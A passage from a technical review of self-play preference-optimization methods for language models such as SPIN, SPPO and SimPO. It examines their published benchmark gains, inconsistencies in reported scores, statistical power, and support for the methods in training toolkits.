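One entry in the same results shows why readers should check individual scores before averages. Wang and colleagues also tested a self-play version of SimPO, a loss without a reference policy. In the final round, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, rises from 30.01 to 39.40. Every other MMLU-Pro score in the table is between 29 and 32. If the correct value is 29.40, the method's final average drops from 49.36 to 48.36, and its apparent recovery in the last round disappears.

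The re-runs are evidence that SPIN can improve an SFT model, but much weaker evidence that it beats further SFT on the same demonstrations.

### How SPPO's gains held up

Chen and colleagues used a GPT-4 Turbo judge to re-score the published SPPO models and the two starting models, which gives a second measurement of the gains.

| | Starting model | After SPPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original scores | 17.11 | 28.53 | 11.4 |
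| Mistral-7B, new scores | 18.84 | 34.90 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, original scores | 22.92 | 38.77 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, new scores | 28.31 | 44.79 | 16.5 |

The gains over the starting models clearly remained when the judge changed, although both judges are versions of GPT-4 and probably share some preferences. The change also raised the final Llama model's score by six points without any further training, so scores from papers that used different judges can't go into one ranking.

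Testing published weights also doesn't show that a new training run would produce an equally good model. The S-SPPO paper describes its DPO and IPO baselines as new implementations, but every AlpacaEval score it gives for them matches the SPPO paper's to the last digit, so those scores shouldn't count as a second experiment. The same paper claims that S-SPPO doubled Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 14.72% to 30.84%, but 14.72% is the raw win rate. The length-controlled rate started at 17.11%, so it rose by a factor of 1.8.

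#### SPPO against DPO in other people's experiments

Most of the other SPPO scores come from researchers presenting a competing method. Their reported lead over SPPO may be inflated, because they had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully. The difference between SPPO and DPO in the same experiment is more trustworthy, since both are baselines and the researchers have little reason to favor either.

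The table shows SPPO's lead over DPO in three sets of experiments. In the first row, the DPO model is Snorkel's.

| Experiments | Starting model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | +2.1 | +2.6 | +0.01 |
| INPO, pairwise judge | Llama-3-8B after SFT | +4.3 | −0.4 | −0.03 |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | +1.6 | −1.7 | −0.01 |

SPPO leads on AlpacaEval in every comparison, but it has no consistent lead on the other two benchmarks. This may be because SPPO lengthens answers less than DPO does, so AlpacaEval's length control helps it. The comparison with Snorkel fits this explanation, but testing it would require answer lengths from the other two experiments.

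The eva results were also inconsistent. SPPO led DPO by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard after the first round but trailed it after the second, though the two losses used different training judges there.

On this evidence, SPPO is a reasonable alternative to iterative DPO, but an engineer with a well-tuned DPO pipeline shouldn't expect a large improvement from switching.

### Tests by people without a rival method

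Li compared 20 preference losses without proposing a new one. The study ran training five times for each loss on one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. The model averaged 52.60% on GSM8K when trained with SPPO's loss and 49.76% with DPO's, a difference of 2.84 points (p = 0.052).

Making nineteen comparisons with DPO raises the odds that a loss will win by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. No loss beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li compares this result with a 2018 study by Lucic and others of generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier. Most of the proposed improvements to those networks also failed to beat the original under equal conditions.

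SPPO's loss could still be better than DPO's, since the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about zero to 5.7 points. Given how much the runs varied, the lead would have needed to be about 5.6 points to pass the stricter threshold. Li states that five runs can detect a one-point effect 80% of the time, but with DPO's standard deviation that would take about 80 runs per loss, even at the ordinary 5% threshold.

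SPPO might also have done better with tuning, since its training loss diverged under the default settings. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training value was exactly the same across all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the variation in their test accuracy, since the evaluation always picked the most likely next token. Some of the apparent variation between runs may therefore have come from the evaluation. Every run trained on a fixed set of pairs, so the study tests SPPO's formula without the repeated rounds of self-play.

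#### Training on fresh answers

The same study compares DPO with SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new answers throughout training and scores each one relative to others for the same problem. SGRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. On the harder MATH problems, which neither method used for training, it led by only 0.08 points.

The large GSM8K lead can't be due to fresh answers alone, because SGRPO also uses a different loss and reward. SGRPO also took about six times as long to train as SFT, which scored 54.4% by imitating correct solutions. The 2025 finding by Lanchantin and others, mentioned earlier, suggests that training needs reasonably recent answers but not a continuous supply of new ones.

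Li also found that rankings change with model size. SimPO rose from last among the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, with 85.8%, while SFT fell from first to last. A team that chooses a loss on a small model should repeat the comparison at the size it plans to deploy.

A model can also score higher because it has learned the expected answer format. A 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the grader looked for the answer anywhere in the text, but 10.7% when it required that format. A method could therefore add 50 points on the strict test without improving the model's mathematics. Formatting may also explain some of verl's 19-point gain on MATH with SPPO, even though verl's developers have no competing method to promote.

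### Adoption

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo-Aligner supported SPIN in the method's first year, alongside SFT, DPO and conventional RLHF (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA designed the toolkit to run on more than a thousand GPUs and to train models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

Supporting SPIN probably took little extra work because the toolkit already supports DPO, which uses the same loss, as Shen and colleagues note. Hugging Face's TRL library has also offered a trainer for Nash-MD, which is more complex to implement because its opponent is a mixture of two models.

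Toolkit support makes a method easier to try, but it is weak evidence that developers rely on the method for deployed models. A company can add a trainer because customers ask for it or because it shares most of its code with an existing one. A technical report that named the method and compared the finished model with one trained by iterative DPO on the same data would be much stronger evidence.
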